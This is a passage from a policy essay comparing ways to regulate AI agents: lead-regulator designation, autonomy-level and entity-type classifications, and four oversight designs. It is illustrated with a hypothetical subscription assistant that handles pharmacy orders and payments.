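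It is best to change an agent's designation when its functions change, but to limit how often that can happen. FDA normally cannot change a designation without the company's consent, so that the company can plan years of trials around it. Agents need a less permanent designation, but a provider would struggle to work with a lead regulator that changed every month. A sensible rule would require the provider to file again before adding a regulated function. A change in the ranking alone would move the agent to a new lead only if it lasted a year, which would also reduce the effect of months that happen to have no strokes. The existing lead would stay in charge until the new one took over.

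This would not catch every change, because customers can find new uses for functions the provider has already listed, and the assistant's behavior may gradually change without it gaining any new ability. The lead regulator would have to look for these changes in the provider's records and in complaints.

#### Sellers can describe an agent to suit themselves

A provider that wanted a lenient lead regulator could easily manipulate a ranking by use. It might count one taxi journey as four tasks: comparing prices, booking the car, confirming the booking and sending a reminder. Adding harmless tasks would not change a ranking by expected harm, but that ranking would rely on data about mistakes, most of which the provider would supply. The provider could also sell the prescription feature as a separate app that works with the assistant. Each product would then have an obvious regulator, but nobody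 would be responsible for how the two worked together.

A binding request before launch would remove some of these opportunities. The provider would have to submit its list of functions, its test results and any companion products, and could not start selling until officials had named a lead regulator. Voluntary contact has been unreliable in Britain, as the four digital regulators told ministers in November. If officials missed the deadline, the role could go to a default lead that legislators had chosen. Legislators should not copy the FDA's rule, which gives the company its own choice of lead when officials are late, because that could put Transport for London in charge of the tablets.

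That default could favour the stricter regime, as EU law does for borderline medicines, but neither banking law nor pharmacy law is stricter in every respect. Legislators could solve this by writing an order of priority into the statute, with risks of bodily injury first, then risks to money, then everything else. The pharmacy regulator would then oversee the subscription assistant, regardless of the invented figures.

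A fixed order would produce some odd results. An assistant that manages a £300,000 pension and orders contact lenses once a year might fall to a health regulator. But officials could apply the order in an afternoon, and a provider could avoid the health regulator only by removing the health function. American agencies would probably need Congress to set the order, because the court in Genus would not let the FDA apply drug law to products that met the device definition.

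#### Agencies cannot exchange their powers

FDA's centres belong to one agency, so the officials in charge of a stent can use both drug and device law. A pharmacy regulator leading on the assistant could not use the FCA's powers over payments, even if the two regulators agreed to it, and might have no power over the assistant itself. DRCF's *Untangling the regulatory landscape* (2025) describes the forum's part in tackling scams as a "supportive, non-enforcement role", which is about as much as agencies can arrange without new legislation.

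This is the most serious objection, and only legislation can answer it. The EU's Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can move powers between authorities. Its new Article 75a gives the AI Office some of the national authorities' powers over systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the office still needs national authorities for some measures, such as using coercion within a member state. Article 75a is also easier to apply than a ranking of functions, because officials usually only have to find out who built the model.

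A more modest law could leave every agency's enforcement powers unchanged and give the lead regulator control of the procedure. The provider would file once, on one timetable, and the other regulators would have to reply. The lead could demand tests of the whole assistant, then pass any problem with payments to the FCA. This would largely avoid the concern about regulators' independence that led the British government to reject a stronger DRCF. But it would be slower in an emergency, unless each regulator could suspend its own part of the service.

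Even with legislation, the lead regulator's own outlook would still influence its decisions. Loosemore worries that rules for agents that use public services will become a subset of the rules for shopping. If a consumer regulator led on a general assistant, it might treat a mistaken claim for disability benefit much like a mistaken order for a television. The duty to consult would help only if the lead had to respond to the objections it received.

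### Classifying agents by autonomy

Other proposals ignore an agent's functions and look at how independently it works. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should pay for harm caused by agents, adapts an idea from self-driving cars. It places an agent on one of five levels by considering:

- **Scope.** Does the agent do a few predefined tasks, or pursue broad goals?
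- **Control.** Does the user or the software decide when to act, and which of them decides how?
- **Access.** Does the agent work in a closed system, on a limited set of websites, or across the open internet?

At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it acts with very little human involvement, so developers bear more of the liability. Interface would often hold the companies behind the agent jointly responsible, so the victim would not have to work out which of them had control. The brief is inconsistent about the middle of the scale. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but in a later passage users are in charge up to that level.

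Interface also uses the levels to decide when strict liability might be suitable. It thinks level 5 agents may be risky enough to justify it, while for level 4 agents the answer depends on safeguards such as spending approvals and limits on which sites the agent can visit. Developers would then have a reason to add such safeguards and keep their products at a lower level.

The subscription assistant chooses both when to order the tablets and how to pay for them, so it probably belongs at level 4 or 5. The provider might bring it down a level by asking the customer to approve each transfer. That would help prevent transfers to the wrong account, but it would not have prevented the missed tablets, because a customer who had forgotten the notice period would have approved the transfer anyway.

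Interface admits that the evidence for the scheme is thin. When the brief appeared in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so nobody could tell whether Britain's liability rules worked. Most of the 2024 Act is still not in force. The analogy with the Act is also loose, because the scheme divides responsibility into five levels, while the Act distinguishes journeys with a person in charge from those without one.

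Interface also recognises that no authority approves agents before people use them. A customer therefore has to take more care in choosing an agent than a passenger does in choosing an authorised car. If the law excused customers from all liability at level 5, some might use a very independent agent carelessly because they expected someone else to pay.

Assigning a level also requires measuring an agent's autonomy, and researchers have no settled way to do that in realistic conditions. The result would depend on the agent's tools and approval settings as well as its model. Customers can change those settings, so two people with the same subscription might be using agents at different levels.

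The larger problem for a safety regulator is that autonomy is only part of risk, as Utah's acne pilot illustrates. The levels also do not identify who should inspect the assistant. They could still help a lead regulator decide how much testing to demand, if it considered the possible harm separately.

### Classifying agents by the kind of entity they are

*Beyond Tools and Persons* proposes a more ambitious classification, covering both robots and software agents. It treats the question of what kind of thing a system is as prior to the question of how risky it is. The assessment has four steps:

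1. Assessors score the system as minimal, moderate or deep on each of four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking.
2. They give priority to the social score. A system with at least moderate social integration is a candidate for the middle tier.
3. They compare the whole pattern of scores with the definitions of the three tiers.
4. If a system is close to a boundary, the authority, the company and representatives of affected people review the case.

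The scores measure how deeply a system takes part in each dimension. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is physical but gets a low physical score because it works in a fixed space and cannot move around by itself.

| Tier | Typical pattern | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | One or two significant dimensions, minimal social score | Diagnostic AI, industrial robot arms | Stronger product liability and safety certification |
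| Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more dimensions, at least moderate social score | AI tutors, companion robots | Duties of care, transparency and some protection against sudden withdrawal |
| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep scores on all four | Possible future general AI | Qualified legal personhood |

(CPST stands for cyber, physical, social and thinking.)

The protection against sudden withdrawal is for the people involved. An elderly person may suffer if a company abruptly switches off a robot that has become a close companion, whether or not the robot feels anything.

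The paper accounts for change more fully than most classifications do. A major update, a long period of use (perhaps 12 months) or reports that people's relationships with a system have changed could trigger a reassessment. A cleaning robot could therefore move to a higher tier because its owner had come to rely on it for company, even if its software had stayed the same.

Companies would assess their own systems first, accredited auditors would check the results, and regulators would settle disputes. A company might try to stay in a lower tier, which the paper calls "tier gaming", for example by removing obvious social cues from a product while keeping subtler features that make people depend on it. Auditors would therefore study how people relate to the system as well as what its designers intended.

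The subscription assistant might score deep on computing, moderate on thinking and minimal on physical action, so its tier would depend on its social score. If assessors rated that minimal, the assistant would join industrial robot arms in the lowest tier, although it can move a customer's savings. If it remembered birthdays and chatted about the customer's family, they might raise the score to moderate and put the assistant in the middle tier, even though its access to the bank account would be the same.

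Social integration is therefore a poor guide to financial or medical risk. It is much more relevant to companion chatbots like those in the Garcia case, where the alleged harm arose from a relationship. The paper acknowledges that systems with little human contact, such as trading algorithms, may need different measures.

Some of the scheme's measures have already been used in robotics and psychology. But nobody has validated the combined score, assessors may disagree about social relationships, and the boundaries between tiers need more precise definitions. The paper proposes trials in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision, and a new annex to the AI Act. The trials should come well before the annex, because the scheme is still a set of hypotheses about which features matter. A legislature that adopted it now would be relying on scores that two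 auditors might not be able to reproduce.

### Other frameworks of 2025 and 2026

Two American states have avoided classifying the agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act apply their heavier duties based on characteristics of the developer, so a large developer cannot avoid them by calling its model a shopping assistant. These laws could also cover faults in a model that many products share. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that they may not cover a highly capable agent from a small company. If the subscription assistant's provider were a start-up, the laws might cover the company that supplied its model but not the start-up, even though the start-up decided how to connect the pharmacy and the bank.

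The list of roles from Singapore's IMDA helps identify which company could have prevented a mistake, but it does not set up an inspection system.

Britain's four digital regulators have done more to describe the problem than to solve it. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that such systems expose gaps in sector-based rules, and that the DRCF paper draws partly on a public call for views in autumn 2025. PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* adds that the paper, published in March 2026, does not set policy. A call for views is reasonable evidence of what companies and experts expect to go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often those problems occur.

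There is no evidence yet that any of these frameworks reduces harm from agents. The choice among them, like the lead-regulator test itself, depends mostly on legal analysis and on experience with other products.

### Four designs compared

The lead-regulator test is one of four broad ways to organise oversight. Regulators could also license each activity separately, as the FCA does in finance. Legislators could divide duties between the company that makes the agent and the company that operates it, as Britain plans to do for self-driving vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Or they could create a legal category for agents and an authority to administer it.

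| Design | Gaps | Duplication | Ease of gaming | Response to updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | Few between listed functions, if the lead tests them together | Low, with one filing and several opinions | Easy if officials rank by use, harder with a fixed order of priority | Fair, if new functions require a new filing |
| Activity-by-activity licensing | Unlisted activities, and mistakes that fall between two licences | High for a general agent | Hard to avoid by relabelling, but companies can stop just short of a listed activity | Good for listed activities, slow for new ones |
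| Separate duties for maker and operator | Few, if someone supervises the whole service | Moderate, because both may test the same things | Moderate, because contracts can blur the roles | Good, if the operator watches the agent in use |
| New category and authority | Few inside the category, more at its edges | High unless it replaces some existing licences | Moderate, because companies can design around the definition | Potentially best, if the authority has enough experts |

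A lead regulator most helps a provider that would otherwise have to deal with five authorities. Customers benefit mainly because one authority must consider the combination. But both benefits need legislation, and choosing the lead can take a great deal of effort, as Prevor's five-year dispute with FDA over a skin wash showed. A fixed order of priority would save much of that effort but would produce some odd assignments.

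A major advantage of activity licensing is that it already exists. Its weakness is that a mistake like the missed tablets falls in a gap between two licences. Adding more licences would help only if one of them covered the combination of activities.

Separate duties for makers and operators would handle that case better than the table might suggest. A maker can test only the sequences it thinks of, but an operator can notice that a payment has failed and tell the customer before Thursday. That warning would probably have prevented the missed tablets even if nobody had thought about notice periods in advance.

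However, the duties must work in practice. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it and must specify how. Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers must assign competent people to this work, but need not carry out the oversight measures the provider specified. Consumer assistants raise a further problem because customers at home cannot realistically act as operators. The law would have to make the provider do the operator's job as well as its own. It would also have to account for irreversible mistakes, since a stop button cannot recover money already sent to a fraudster.

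A practical scheme could combine parts of these designs. Existing licences would continue to cover regulated activities. The assistant's provider would have an operator's duty to supervise the whole service, and a lead regulator would check that the provider did so. The fixed order of priority would be enough to choose the lead, which would need control of the procedure and the power to demand tests but could leave most enforcement to the other regulators. This scheme would require much less legislation than a new authority.

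The case for a new authority is stronger where existing regulators have no relevant expertise. Ritchie and colleagues propose a new British regulator for the development of the most advanced AI, but not a separate one for everyday agents. Their concern about agents is an "accountability loophole" for people who neither know nor intend what their agents do. They suggest that the government extend existing regulators' remits or create a single legal framework for agents across all sectors. They prefer general principles on criminal liability to amending the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and dozens of other laws separately.

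Such a framework could close the loophole without a new organisation, which would be expensive to staff. The EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, against a target of 140, and the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people working on the AI Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, senior technical jobs pay $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute, while technical staff at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, earn $200,000 to $340,000. METR employs about 30 people and works almost entirely on risks from agents. An authority for all agents would need people with the same skills, and others who understood pharmacies, savings accounts and taxis.
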